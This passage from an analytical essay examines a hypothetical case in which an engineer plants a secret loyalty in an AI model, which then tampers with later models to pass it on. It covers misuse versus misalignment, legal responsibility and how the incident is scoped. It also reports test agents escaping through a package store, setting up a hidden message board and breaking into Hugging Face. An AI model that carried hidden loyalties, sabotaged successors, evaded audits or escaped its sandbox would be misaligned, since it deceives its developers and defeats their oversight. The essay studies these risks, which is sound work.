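Suppose, though, that the recruited employee keeps sabotaging models after his government has dissolved the service that recruited him. The sabotage could still be called the state's attack while he was only out of touch with the service, but once the service is gone, only the employee is left. By this comparison, Model 2 is like the employee who has lost contact, because the engineer is alive when it tampers with Model 3, and Model 3 is like the employee whose service no longer exists. The attacker in the full sense, somebody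 with a purpose and agents to serve it, would then disappear between Model 3 and Model 4, one step later than the argument for misalignment puts the change. Models began doing the engineer's tampering for her much earlier, when Model 1 passed the loyalty to Model 2.

Pistillo and colleagues would see less of a break. In earlier work they argued that misaligned agents are a new form of insider risk, because a company that gives an agent an employee's permissions also gives it an insider's opportunities. On that view, one insider has taken over from another. This suits their aim of warning governments about what such an agent could do from the inside, for which it makes little difference whether the agent's goal came from a dead engineer or from a flaw in training. The view is less useful for deciding between the two labels, because people say "misuse" when the insider is human and "misalignment"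 when it is a model.

### Whether anything became misaligned

Model 1 already pursued a goal that its developer did not intend, and anyone who thinks the case became misalignment at Model 3 has to explain that. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a misaligned system as one whose goals do not correspond to what its designers want them to be. By that description, Model 1 was misaligned as soon as the engineer had finished with it, and its goal did not change when the company dismissed her or when she died. The change between Model 1 and Model 4 therefore can't be from an aligned model to a misaligned one.

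One reply is that Model 1 was at least aligned with the engineer. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use "alignment target" for whoever a system is supposed to be aligned with. They count designers who modify a safe system to align it with their own malevolent goals among the people who might misuse a very capable one. In their terms, the engineer aligned Model 1 with herself as the target. On this view, Model 4 does differ from Model 1, because it is no longer aligned with a living person who could correct it, or with any living person at all.

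This reply justifies the word "became", but the company was never the target of the loyalty the engineer implanted, and from the company's point of view all four models are in the same condition. The reply also makes the label depend on whether a dead woman can still be an alignment target, which takes us back to Epicurus and Pitcher. A company with a compromised model should not have to settle that question before choosing a label.

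The case also fits poorly with the trade-off between misuse and misalignment. When a model has one target, aligning it better with that target lowers the risk of misalignment and may raise the risk of misuse. Here there were two rival targets, and each step that aligned Model 1 more closely with the engineer made it less aligned with the company. The engineer's success therefore raised both risks, at least from the company's point of view.

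### An act and a condition

The simplest answer to the objection is to drop the claim that the case changed from misuse into misalignment, because misuse is something a person does and misalignment is a state of a model.

1. Misuse is an act. Someone does it at a particular time, and then it is over.
2. Misalignment is a condition. It lasts as long as a model's goals differ from those its developer intended.
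3. The engineer committed misuse when she tampered with Model 1 and when she ordered it to pass the loyalty on.
4. All four models have been misaligned with the company from the start.
5. So both labels apply from the start, and her departure ended only the acts.

Misuse can name the act of planting a loyalty, and misalignment the model's resulting condition, just as arson is an act and a fire is a condition. We then need not ask when one became the other. Some of the literature on secret loyalties implicitly draws this distinction. The essay on schemer motivations calls planted goals "intentional misalignment", which combines an act and a condition. Banerjee and Aarne's account of model subversion also combines them, since attackers embed malicious behaviour so that the model itself advances their interests. The distinction also explains Google DeepMind's view that an auditor can judge misalignment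 from the model alone but needs to know the circumstances to judge misuse.

Using both labels keeps the best point on each side, that the engineer's deliberate act still counts and that Model 4's present state does not depend on anyone directing it. Both labels also fit when the misalignment comes before the misuse. A reader of the essay on schemer motivations described a chief executive who makes a deal with a model that is already misaligned. While the deal holds, the model is in effect secretly loyal to him, though nobody has given it a lasting disposition to favour him.

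That example also shows a weakness in applying both labels. The engineer's case and the chief executive's deal get the same description, that somebody committed misuse and a model is misaligned. But the engineer's act caused the misalignment, since Model 4 would not be loyal to her if she had never touched Model 1, whereas the chief executive took advantage of a model that was already misaligned. The argument for misuse was right that this difference matters, and the two labels alone don't show it. Anyone who uses both therefore has to add the causal link, for instance by recording that Model 4's misalignment results from the misuse of Model 1.

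Model 2's tampering with Model 3 is harder to classify. It looks like an act, because it happened at a particular time and Model 2 did it to serve a goal, but the position holds that only people act and that models merely have conditions. One could treat the tampering as an effect of Model 2's condition, as a cough is an effect of an infection and also spreads it. That works well if the loyalty passed through hidden signals. It works badly if Model 2 looked for an opening and would have tried another route had the company blocked the one it used, because a cough doesn't look for ways to spread an infection.

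Alternatively, we could apply "misuse" to models and say that Model 2 misused the access the company had given it. That is natural English, and it fits the habit of treating misaligned agents as insiders. But "misuse" would then no longer imply a human wrongdoer, which is the main thing people want the word to convey. A separate phrase, such as "tampering by a model", avoids this confusion, and an investigator would then have three things to record about the engineer's case instead of two.

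The position also implies that the models do not change when the engineer leaves or when she dies. Both events seem to matter to the company's defenders, though, which suggests that the position is incomplete.

### Nine differences between planted loyalties and accidental goals

*How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* lists nine ways a planted loyalty differs from a goal that emerges by accident. Four concern the goal's origin and apply to anything an attacker plants, while the other five concern its content and apply to any loyalty, planted or accidental. Most of the nine help the defenders. We can ask whether each still holds after the engineer has lost access, and again after she has died.

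An attacker, even one who works for the company, has to act on the training process from outside, at points the defenders control. They can block her with access controls, code review and a rule that several people must approve a change, or trace her afterwards through logs, data and code history. In one experiment with hidden objectives, auditors identified a model's goal after they found the training data that had planted it. Lamerton and Roger also did better by checking training data than by questioning the model.

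If the company keeps records of how the engineer tampered with Model 1, they may still exist after she is gone. The later steps have no such separate record, because Model 2 was doing work the company had assigned to it. Its tampering must have left some trace, since, as Kwon argues, a model can't pass on a loyalty without touching its successor's development. But that trace would be among the records of its legitimate work.

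The attacker is also an intelligent adversary. The engineer could learn which audits the company runs and rework Model 1 until it passed them, even on her own computers. A training process that produces a bad goal by accident can do neither. After her dismissal there is still an intelligent adversary, but it is now Model 2. It may know the audits well, since Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at AI companies already generate the data and environments for testing other models, and filter and summarise the findings. But it probably lacks computing power outside the company.

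But an accidentally misaligned Model 2 would be just as intelligent and well placed to interfere with Model 3. The contrast between a clever attacker and a mindless training process applies only to the first model in each lineage, because from the next generation on, both lineages may have a clever attacker.

Deterrence disappears in stages. The prospect of prison might have stopped the engineer from tampering with Model 1. After her dismissal, it can't prevent what Model 2 does, though until she dies it might still persuade her to tell the company what to look for. Nobody knows whether threats would deter a model. Banerjee and Aarne list retraining and decommissioning as the consequences for a misaligned agent that is caught, but a model that expects to lose its loyalty this way might have more reason to pass it to a successor first.

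An attacker also has to solve a version of the alignment problem, because she wins only if the model acquires the exact goal she wanted, while the company loses if it acquires any hidden goal. She might hand power to models that seem loyal but turn out to have a different goal, in which case she and the company both lose. This risk might deter some attackers, but the essay's author doubts that it would deter many, since plenty might accept a 90% risk of an AI takeover in return for a 10% chance of a loyal superintelligence.

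Once the engineer has planted the loyalty, the difficulty of alignment can no longer protect the company from her, but it still affects the copying, because Model 2 has to solve the same problem to give Model 3 the same goal. In the discussion under *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a co-author explained that the threat they had in mind assumes people are decently good at giving models the goals they choose. If so, models may be good at it too, and the loyalty is more likely to reach Model 4 intact. The conditions that made the engineer's attack feasible would also support calling Model 4 a case of misuse. If alignment is very hard, she may well have failed at the start, or the goal may have drifted far from hers by Model 4.

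The five differences that concern content last longer. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats the specific principal as the defenders' main starting point, because auditors can test for loyalty to particular names. Kwon adds that each test takes far more work than typing in a suspected trigger, because it has to tell real favouritism from noise. The tests get no harder after the engineer leaves, provided that someone thinks to check for loyalty to former staff, including those who have died.

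A loyal model must recognise the person it is loyal to, so defenders can impersonate her. This is easier once she has been dismissed, because she can no longer access the model to contradict the impostor. It is easier still after she dies, as long as the model doesn't know she is dead.

The remaining differences are in what the model will do and who will help it. Besides the engineer who planted its loyalty, a loyal model probably has allies in other models that the engineer made loyal. After the engineer dies, those models may still give it enough help if older models in the lineage are still running. A model that accidentally acquires a goal such as making paperclips starts with no allies, but if it has built its own successor, it has one by the next generation.

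| Difference | After her dismissal | After her death |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker acts on the training process from outside | Only in old records, because Model 2 tampers from inside | No further change |
| The attacker is an intelligent adversary | Yes, but the adversary is now a model | No further change |
| Threats can deter the attacker | They can't stop the spread, but might make her talk | No |
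| The attacker must solve a version of alignment | No longer a barrier to her, but still a source of copying errors | No further change |
| The list of possible principals is short | Yes, if it includes former staff | Yes, if it includes the dead and the goal still refers to her |
| The model must recognise its principal | Yes, and she can no longer expose an impostor | Yes, until the model learns that she is dead |
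| Loyalty limits what the model will do | Yes | In part: it need not keep her alive, but her known scruples may still bind it |
| The model has allies | Yes, though she is a weaker one | Only other loyal models |
| The content of the goal is unclear | Yes, and the model can't ask her | Yes, and nobody can ever correct it |

The split between origin and content predicts fairly well which differences between misuse and misalignment last. Those that depend on a living attacker end when she loses access, or pass to the models. Those that depend on what the model aims at last as long as the aim does, though her death weakens them somewhat. The days of her dismissal and death therefore matter, even though the models' misalignment is the same before and after them. When the company dismisses her, it loses most of its means of stopping the attacker, and when she dies, it loses the only person who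 could have explained the attack.

Of the four combinations in the essay's grid, Model 4 now behaves most like an accidental loyalty with an identifiable principal and no attacker to catch. The essay treats accidental loyalties as less worrying than planted ones because a principal who never plotted anything is more likely to report the model than to use it, though its author guesses that at least two heads of AI companies would side with a model that turned out to be loyal to them. Model 4's principal, the engineer, is dead and can neither use the model nor report it.

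## Who is responsible at each stage

When auditors find the loyalty in Model 4, the company has to work out who is to blame and who must remove it. Blame depends on what someone did and what they knew at the time, while the duty to repair depends mostly on who can stop the harm now. If someone dumps chemicals in a field overnight, the farmer is blameless but still has to keep his cattle away in the morning. Often the person to blame is also the one who must make the repair. That is no longer possible once the company dismisses the engineer, who is most to blame but can no longer access the models.

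### The engineer

The engineer is to blame for Model 2 under any account of responsibility. She tampered with Model 1 and gave the order, and she could have undone both while she had her job.

Responsibility for Model 3 is harder to assign, because the loyalty went further than she had ordered. The closest decided case is *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction of Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student who had released a worm to show how poor network security was. The worm checked whether each computer already had a copy and usually did not install another if it did. Morris worried that programmers would fake the result of that check, so he made the worm copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often it would run the check. Computers crashed at universities and military sites, and each site spent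 between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with the worm.

The statute punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or blocked authorised use, causing a loss of at least $1,000. Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The court disagreed, because an earlier version of the law had applied a mental-state requirement to both, and in 1986 Congress kept it only for the access. It was therefore enough that Morris had intended the access. His sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

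Under a rule like that, the engineer could not defend herself by saying that she had never thought about Model 3. But the court was interpreting a single clause, which Congress has since rewritten. One of the current offences requires intent to cause damage. The others don't require that intent, but they apply only if the access was unauthorised.

The engineer's case differs most from Morris's on access. Morris argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley. The court rejected this because his worm guessed passwords and entered computers where he had no account. The engineer, however, was employed to work on Model 1. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in return for a bribe had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database.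 Prosecutors would therefore probably do better to charge her with intentional damage, which covers impairing the integrity of a program. Banerjee and Aarne note in *AI Integrity* that, as far as they know, nobody has tested the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against authorised employees who subvert models. If she had been working for a foreign government, the Economic Espionage Act would clearly apply.

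Her lawyer might also point out that Model 2 acted on its own initiative. Courts have dealt with similar intermediaries before. In the English case *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse poison and said it was medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder, although the poison reached the baby by a route she never planned. The case supports holding the engineer responsible if she wanted the loyalty to spread. It gives weaker support if she wanted only an assistant for herself, because the mother got the result she intended.

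If the engineer says nothing after her dismissal, her silence is a simpler reason to blame her at Model 3, whatever she originally intended. She can't repair anything by then, but she can still warn the company, because she knows that Model 2 is loyal to her and that models help to build other models. Morris tried to warn people when he saw what his worm was doing. He and a friend sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it, though the network was so clogged that it arrived too late.

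### After her death

Criminal courts do not try the dead. US federal courts also usually throw out a conviction if the defendant dies before the appeal is over. A jury convicted Kenneth Lay, the founder of the energy company Enron, in May 2006. He died in July, and a judge threw out the conviction in October. (Massachusetts abandoned this practice in 2019.) The engineer is dead by Model 4, so no court will ever find her guilty, even though she planted the loyalty.

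Under England's Law Reform (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1934, most civil claims against a person continue after her death against her estate, meaning the property she leaves. The Act also covers harm that occurs only after her death, by treating the claim as if it had existed while she was alive. Someone injured by Model 4 could therefore sue the estate of the person who tampered with Model 1, if a court accepted that the tampering caused the injury.

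The estate of the person who planted the loyalty may not have enough money to compensate victims. Executors distribute estates, the time for claims can be short, and in common-law countries heirs generally owe no more than they received. An engineer's savings would also cover very little of the harm a widely used model could do. Most American states do not allow punitive damages against an estate, because the wrongdoer can no longer be punished, but they still allow compensation.

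### A principal who didn't plant the loyalty

If the engineer had made the models loyal to a politician she admired, much as Lamerton and Roger did for their experiment, the politician would not be to blame for Model 2, Model 3 or Model 4 as long as he didn't know about the loyalty. He would benefit from it, but people often benefit from wrongs they had no part in.

The politician's position changes when he finds out about the loyalty, perhaps because Model 3 starts sending him information that no outsider should have. English law has an offence for a similar situation. Someone who knows that a bank has wrongly credited money to his account, and dishonestly does nothing to have the credit cancelled, commits a crime even if he never asked for the money. The politician's duty seems about as easy to meet, since he need only tell the company and perhaps let its auditors use his name and writing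 style in their tests.

If the beneficiary stays silent and uses the favours, he becomes a wrongdoer from that day, though he is not responsible for the original tampering or the earlier copies. If he outlives the engineer, Model 4 will still have a living beneficiary who knows what it is doing for him. Under the present-goal test, the case would again be misuse, this time by someone who took no part in training the models.

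### The developer

The company is the engineer's victim, but it may also owe something to everyone the models harm. Its fault differs between the models. Model 2 became loyal because one employee could alter a model and direct its work without anyone noticing, and Model 3 because the company let Model 2 help train it without adequate checks. If the company had dismissed the engineer because it suspected tampering, its failure to examine the models she had worked on would be much worse. Once the audit finds the loyalty in Model 4, the company can't excuse any later harm by saying it didn't know.

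In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, used his access to put the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues online because of a grudge against the company. Some of them sued Morrisons, and in 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the company was not liable for the leak, because Skelton was pursuing a personal vendetta and not doing his employer's business. A company could make much the same argument about the engineer who planted a loyalty in its model.

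That defence would not work under European product liability law, which doesn't depend on fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products, including software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date settled by a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive, from 1985, so the two should operate side by side for about ten years, according to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Models from the same lineage could therefore fall under different directives.

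Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), as adopted, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. The directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start, treat providers of AI systems as manufacturers. They add that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

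The engineer's part in the harm doesn't reduce the company's liability, because under Article 13 a manufacturer's liability stays the same when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. An employee might not count as a third party, but the company would still be liable because the product was defective when it went on sale and the directive doesn't require fault. The company would not be liable if someone had taken the models against its will, but it released them itself.

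The company's best defence would be that nobody could have found the loyalty. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect could not be discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the company knew. The poor results of Lamerton and Roger's black-box audits could support this defence, but a claimant would certainly point out that Lamerton and Roger did better when they checked the training data.

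The company's defence can also weaken after release. The recitals refer to knowledge during the whole time the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still supply updates is in control. If a better auditing method appears while Model 3 is still on sale, the defence could fail even though it would have succeeded on the day of release. Member states may also keep existing laws that rule the defence out, or rule it out for particular categories of product.

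Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that they don't use professionally. If Model 4 hides a flaw in another AI system and that system injures someone, the victim may have a claim, provided a court accepts that the hidden defect caused the injury. If Model 3 biases a comparison in favour of the engineer's testing method and a rival firm loses business, the rival has no claim under the directive.

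For losses like that, the rival would have to rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with fault-based claims, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents with AI agents have revived the argument over who should pay for harm, including harm during testing and before a product goes on sale. Model 2 might do all its damage in that period. Stanciuc (2026) describes lawmakers' disagreement about bringing back the withdrawn rules in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

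Even the product rules are arriving at different times in different countries. According to Legal 500, Germany was well ahead with its national law in October 2026 and Spain was not. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found no published Irish draft five days before the deadline. Britain is still only consulting on whether to treat software as a product, and the final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

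### The second company

The company that trained its model on the output of one of Model 3's products had no dealings with the engineer. It is still the manufacturer of its own model, so an injured person could claim compensation from it under the directive without showing that it was careless.

Whether the second company could then recover the money from the first depends on what it took. If it had built its model from Model 3's weights, those weights could count as a defective component. The makers of a component and of the finished product are each liable to the victim in full and can divide the liability between themselves. But the second company took only text, which looks more like information than a component, and the recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. Its claim would have to rest on contract or ordinary negligence, and would be weak if it had broken the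 first company's terms by training on the output.

A developer whose model unknowingly picked up the loyalty from its training data bears little blame. The developer should have inspected that data, though the loyalty might have passed through signals that no inspection would have revealed. It must repair the model once someone warns it, because nobody else can test or withdraw the model.

### An heir who finds the password

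The engineer's niece inherits her aunt's flat and finds a notebook with the password in it, but she does not inherit any blame. Any claims against her aunt are paid from the estate, not the niece's own savings. The password gives her no right to use the models, and if she doesn't know what the password is for, she has no duty to do anything about it.

If she works it out, she is in roughly the same position as the politician who discovers a loyalty to himself. Most legal systems don't require people to report what they merely happen to know, so she may be legally free to burn the notebook. That seems morally wrong, since the password could help the company find out which models respond to it, and she would lose nothing by handing it over.

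If she types it in and gives orders, she commits a new misuse and is solely responsible for those orders. She probably has no better claim to authorised access than Morris had when his worm guessed passwords. Her aunt shares some of the blame for making the theft possible, as would someone who built a secret door and left the key lying around. The company also shares that blame if it has left Model 4 running after the audit found the loyalty.

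### Who clears up when the culprit is gone

The United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* (Protocol V) sets out who must clear munitions that failed to explode or that an army abandoned. The party that controls the land after the fighting must mark and clear it, regardless of who used the munitions. A party that used them but doesn't control the land must help "where feasible", with money, equipment, expertise or people. Parties must also record what they fired or left behind and share that information once the fighting stops, as far as practicable and subject to their legitimate security interests.

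Under Protocol V, the party with the shells in its soil does most of the work of clearing them, and the party that fired them helps where it can. A speaker in the United Nations record of a 2006 review conference described the protocol as laying down the principle that the polluter pays, which overstates what it requires of the polluter.

The company is like the party that controls the land. Only it can retrain or withdraw its models, so it must act without waiting for blame to be apportioned. The engineer is like the army that has gone home. After her dismissal, she can still provide information, such as what she changed, what she told Model 1 and what the password is. At the Model 4 stage, the company has only what she wrote down. Losing control of the models doesn't end her duty to share what she knows. The treaty requires a party that abandoned munitions to hand over its records, even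 though it defines abandoned munitions partly by that party's loss of control over them.

But the comparison with unexploded shells is weak in several places. A loyalty can pass into new models that the company is building, so any delay leaves more to clear, whereas a shell stays where it fell. The state that fired the shells still exists after its soldiers die, but an engineer who dies leaves only an estate. The company also gave Model 2 its work, while the people who live on a battlefield had no say in the shells being there.

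Protocol V also excludes mines and booby traps, and an implanted loyalty is more like a booby trap than a dud shell because someone hid it on purpose. A separate protocol to the same convention, amended in 1996, covers mines and booby traps. It puts more responsibility on the party that laid them than Protocol V does, but it too leaves the clearing to whoever now controls the ground and has the other side assist.

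| Party | Model 2: she orders it | Model 3: dismissed, no order | Model 4: dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | To blame, and able to undo it | To blame for her silence, and for the spread if she meant or could foresee it; can only warn | Still to blame, but beyond prosecution; claims go to her estate |
| A principal who never asked | Nothing while he doesn't know | Must report it if he finds out | To blame if he knows and keeps it |
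| The developer | At fault if its controls on staff were weak | At fault if it let Model 2 work unchecked; liable for defective products in any case | Must repair, and is to blame for harm it allows after the audit |
| The second company | Not involved | Liable for its own model; slight blame | Must test its model once warned |
| An heir with the password | Not involved | Not involved | Nothing for finding it; to blame for using it |

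### Whether anyone is missing from the table

The table has no row for the models, and some philosophers think this leaves a gap in responsibility. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only if they control it, which includes being able to predict what it will do. He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't predict this, even in principle, so society must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. Model 3's loyalty looks like an example, because the engineer had lost control of Model 2, the company did not know what Model 2 was doing, and few people think that today's models can deserve blame.

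One answer is that losing control is no excuse if you caused the loss yourself. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza call this tracing, because it traces responsibility back to a time when the person did have control. The engineer had control when she gave Model 1 its goal. Manuel Vargas has objected that people often could not have foreseen the later harm at that earlier time, and tracing does fail for consequences that she had no way to foresee. But a loyal model passing on its loyalty is foreseeable, at least to someone who had already ordered a model to do exactly that.

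Another answer is that the company is responsible. Sven Nyholm argues that robots usually act under people who set their goals and can stop or change them, so responsibility stays with those people. His argument applies well to a company that watches what Model 2 does, but less well where people review almost none of what the models do, as Pistillo and colleagues estimated for one leading company. Even so, a company that chooses to watch so little is responsible for that choice. It need not have predicted Model 2's exact method to be responsible, because researchers had warned that a model might tamper with its successor.

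Matthias's responsibility gap does appear in one version of the case, where the loyalty reached Model 3 through hidden signals in Model 2's text before any researcher had discovered that traits could pass this way. Neither the company nor the engineer, who wanted an assistant only for herself, could have known about the transfer. Nobody would be to blame for Model 3, and in many countries the defence for undiscoverable defects might also leave the victims without compensation. The excuse of ignorance became much weaker once Cloud and colleagues published their results on hidden transfer.

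John Danaher describes a different gap, the retribution gap. When a machine does serious harm, people want to punish somebody, and there may be nobody who deserves it. The engineer's death creates a similar gap at Model 4. She deserves punishment but can no longer be punished, and the people who remain were careless at worst. The danger is that they will be punished in her place.

### When the manipulator is itself a model

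If models could ever be responsible for what they do, Models 2, 3 and 4 might have an excuse, since something else gave them their goals. Philosophers have studied this excuse with invented cases about people. Derk Pereboom describes a man, Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first version, neuroscientists produce his reasoning moment by moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, his community trained him strictly to be selfish, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible in the first version and that no difference between the versions affects his responsibility. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the last version either. Alfred Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will do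 a particular thing thirty years later.

Both philosophers use these cases to debate free will, but they also suggest that blame passes back to the manipulator. In the lineage, it would pass from Model 3 to Model 2, then to Model 1, and finally to the engineer, where it would stop because nobody had tampered with her. How much blame she deserves depends on how closely she resembles Diana, who knows everything and aims at one act. The engineer knew roughly what she was starting but could not have foreseen Model 4 in particular.

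There may be nobody to blame, though. Some critics replied to Pereboom that Plum escapes blame only because the neuroscientists used him. Pereboom answered by replacing them with a machine that had come into existence by chance, with no designer. Plum still seems to him not responsible, and now nobody else is either. A lineage of models would be similar if the first model's loyalty arose by accident in training and each later model inherited it from the one before. Whether any person was to blame would depend on how carefully the company had conducted that first training run.

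Harry Frankfurt thinks that someone who wholeheartedly endorses what he is doing is responsible for it, however he came to want it. He also distinguishes full responsibility from sole responsibility. If one person deliberately makes another an addict, and the addict takes the drug willingly, both may be fully responsible for his taking it. On this view, if Model 2 is capable of responsibility, it could be fully to blame for Model 3 without reducing the engineer's blame.

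### Whether the label lets somebody off

Blaming one party more does not have to mean blaming another less, but people who argue about labels tend to assume it does. They therefore worry that calling the case misalignment excuses the tamperer, and that calling it misuse excuses the developer. Companies have used both kinds of explanation. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions. Two months later, when Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions, xAI blamed the model's own reasoning. xAI was responsible for the product both times, whether or not its explanations were true, and both times it said it would make changes.

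Some laws apply in much the same way whether the harm is labelled misuse or misalignment. Under the Product Liability Directive, a victim has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, though a court may sometimes presume the defect or the link. The victim does not need to know that the engineer existed. In criminal law, the engineer's offence would be complete when she damaged Model 1, even if Model 4 were later called misaligned. According to Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*, a single article of Italy's criminal code, in force since 30 September 2026, punishes both people who leave out mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI systems and people who unlawfully alter such systems, if their conduct endangers life or safety. A prosecutor could charge the engineer and a negligent manager over the same model, if it counted as high-risk.

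The labels "misuse" and "misalignment" matter more where a claim depends on fault. Morrisons won because the court saw the leak as one man's vendetta, and a company that calls its case misuse is asking for the same treatment. It would show that its access controls were reasonable and say little about how it checked Model 2's work. If it called the case misalignment, it could point to the standard alignment tests it had run and say little about how one employee was able to alter a model alone. A court should examine both the access controls and the checks on the models, whichever label the company uses, because either might have stopped the loyalty before Model 4.

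The tamperer could argue that Model 2 decided to pass the loyalty on, so its decision, not hers, caused what followed. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in *Causation in the Law* (1959), held that another person's free, deliberate and informed later act generally breaks the link between a wrong and a harm. Model 2 isn't a person, and it acted on a goal that she had given to Model 1. Calling the outcome "misalignment" would help her only if it persuaded a court to treat the model as an independent wrongdoer.

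A company with a Model 4 is probably more tempted to call the problem misuse than misalignment. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a nearby human who had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. Unlike Elish's operators, the engineer really did something wrong. That makes it easy to blame her for the company's own failures too. Since she is dead, she can't point them out, though her estate might if someone sued it.

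## How far the incident extends and how it is reported

If the company blames the engineer, it will probably investigate her by checking when she logged in, what she changed, who approved the changes and which other models she could reach. That investigation can stop at the day of her dismissal. If the company thinks it has found a misaligned model, investigators will start from Model 4, ask which model trained it, and then ask what else that model helped to build, with no obvious place to stop.

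People tend to decide which dates, systems and organisations belong to the incident according to whether they have labelled it misuse or misalignment. Investigators who follow the engineer's access might find another model she tampered with, which a search of the lineage would miss because that model was never used to train anything. But they would not reach the second company, where she never worked.

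### Three ways to count the case

Counting only what the engineer did at the start gives one act, tampering with Model 1. A prosecutor might well count it this way. But the count would be the same if the company had found the loyalty the next morning, so it doesn't measure how far the loyalty spread.

If every deliberate step counts as an act, there were four: her tampering and the three times a model passed the loyalty on. Her order to Model 1 would be a fifth if counted separately. This count is the most useful for finding which safeguards failed, since a check could have stopped the loyalty at each step. But it leaves out the second company's model, because nobody meant to make that model loyal. The total would be lower if the loyalty had reached Model 3 through hidden signals in Model 2's text, even though the same number of models would be loyal.

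The count of affected models is seven, across two companies: Models 1 to 4, the two products made from Model 3, and the second company's model. It drops to five if the products are treated as versions of Model 3. The models may not be equally affected, since one product may have lost most of the loyalty in further training and the second company's model may never have picked it up. The count would rise if investigators found discarded experimental models or copies that customers had adapted.

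### The work that loyal models did

None of these counts includes what the loyal models produced. Models 2 and 3 did the work of engineers and researchers, so they left behind code, training data, test results and advice.

*AI Integrity* opens with a hypothetical case in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a coding agent so that it puts subtle security flaws into American software. Its developer finds out nine months after release. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and the government and companies can't tell the safe code from the poisoned code. They therefore treat every system updated in those months as compromised, so a single act of poisoning one model affects most of the economy.

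The engineer's case could spread in a similar way through safety decisions, since Models 2, 3 and 4 all made her testing method look better to staff than it was. Suppose the company relied on their work when it approved an unrelated image generator. The image generator has no hidden loyalty and isn't part of the lineage, but the company can no longer trust the tests it passed. Other companies that adopted the method because of Model 2's biased comparison have the same problem with models the engineer's employer has never seen.

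Nobody could reread everything the loyal models did. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Their figures for flagged transcripts imply that Anthropic's agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week.

Knowing about the engineer narrows the search. Investigators who know that she cared about her testing method and money can start with comparisons of testing methods, summaries of her method's results, and payments. So whether a company calls the case misalignment or misuse, it has a practical reason to look for the person behind it and needs the lineage to trace her influence.

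### When the incident begins and ends

A misuse investigation would date the start of the incident to the tampering with Model 1. A misalignment investigation has good reason to do the same, because that was when the first model in the lineage stopped pursuing the company's goals. In practice the dates could still differ, for example if investigators work backwards from Model 4, run out of logs at Model 2 and conclude that the incident began there.

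It is harder to say when the incident ends. If the incident is what the engineer did, it ended when Model 1 had carried out her order, or at the latest when the company dismissed her, and the company could have closed the file before Model 3 became loyal. If the incident is the loyalty she left behind, her death does not affect when it ends. It lasts until no model, including the second company's, is running with the loyalty, and arguably until somebody has repeated the tests that the loyal models influenced.

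One end date may not be enough if the engineer's niece finds the password and gives Model 4 orders. Investigators who focus on people would treat this as a new incident with a new culprit, while those who focus on the model lineage would add it to the existing file. Both approaches are reasonable, so it is probably sensible to open a new record and link it to the old one.

### How OpenAI set the boundaries in the Hugging Face case

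A real case shows how much the reported extent of an incident depends on who sets its dates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The case involved no implanted loyalty. The agents were trying to pass a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

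OpenAI's technical report places the break-in between 11 and 13 July and lists earlier events under "Relevant Activity Prior to Incident". The earliest was on 8 May, when an agent in a training run tried to reach the internet through a shared store of software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note there to ask whether any other agent had a file it needed. Such notes grew into a message board that OpenAI had not intended. By 26 May, agents had used the package store to get onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this. A security alert on 27 June led responders to the message board, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop the test. OpenAI took the compromised store offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests two days later.

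A few days in July are enough to establish which company was attacked and when, but explaining why the agents behaved this way means including May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's account, emphasizes May and says OpenAI concluded that the failure was one of alignment as much as of security.

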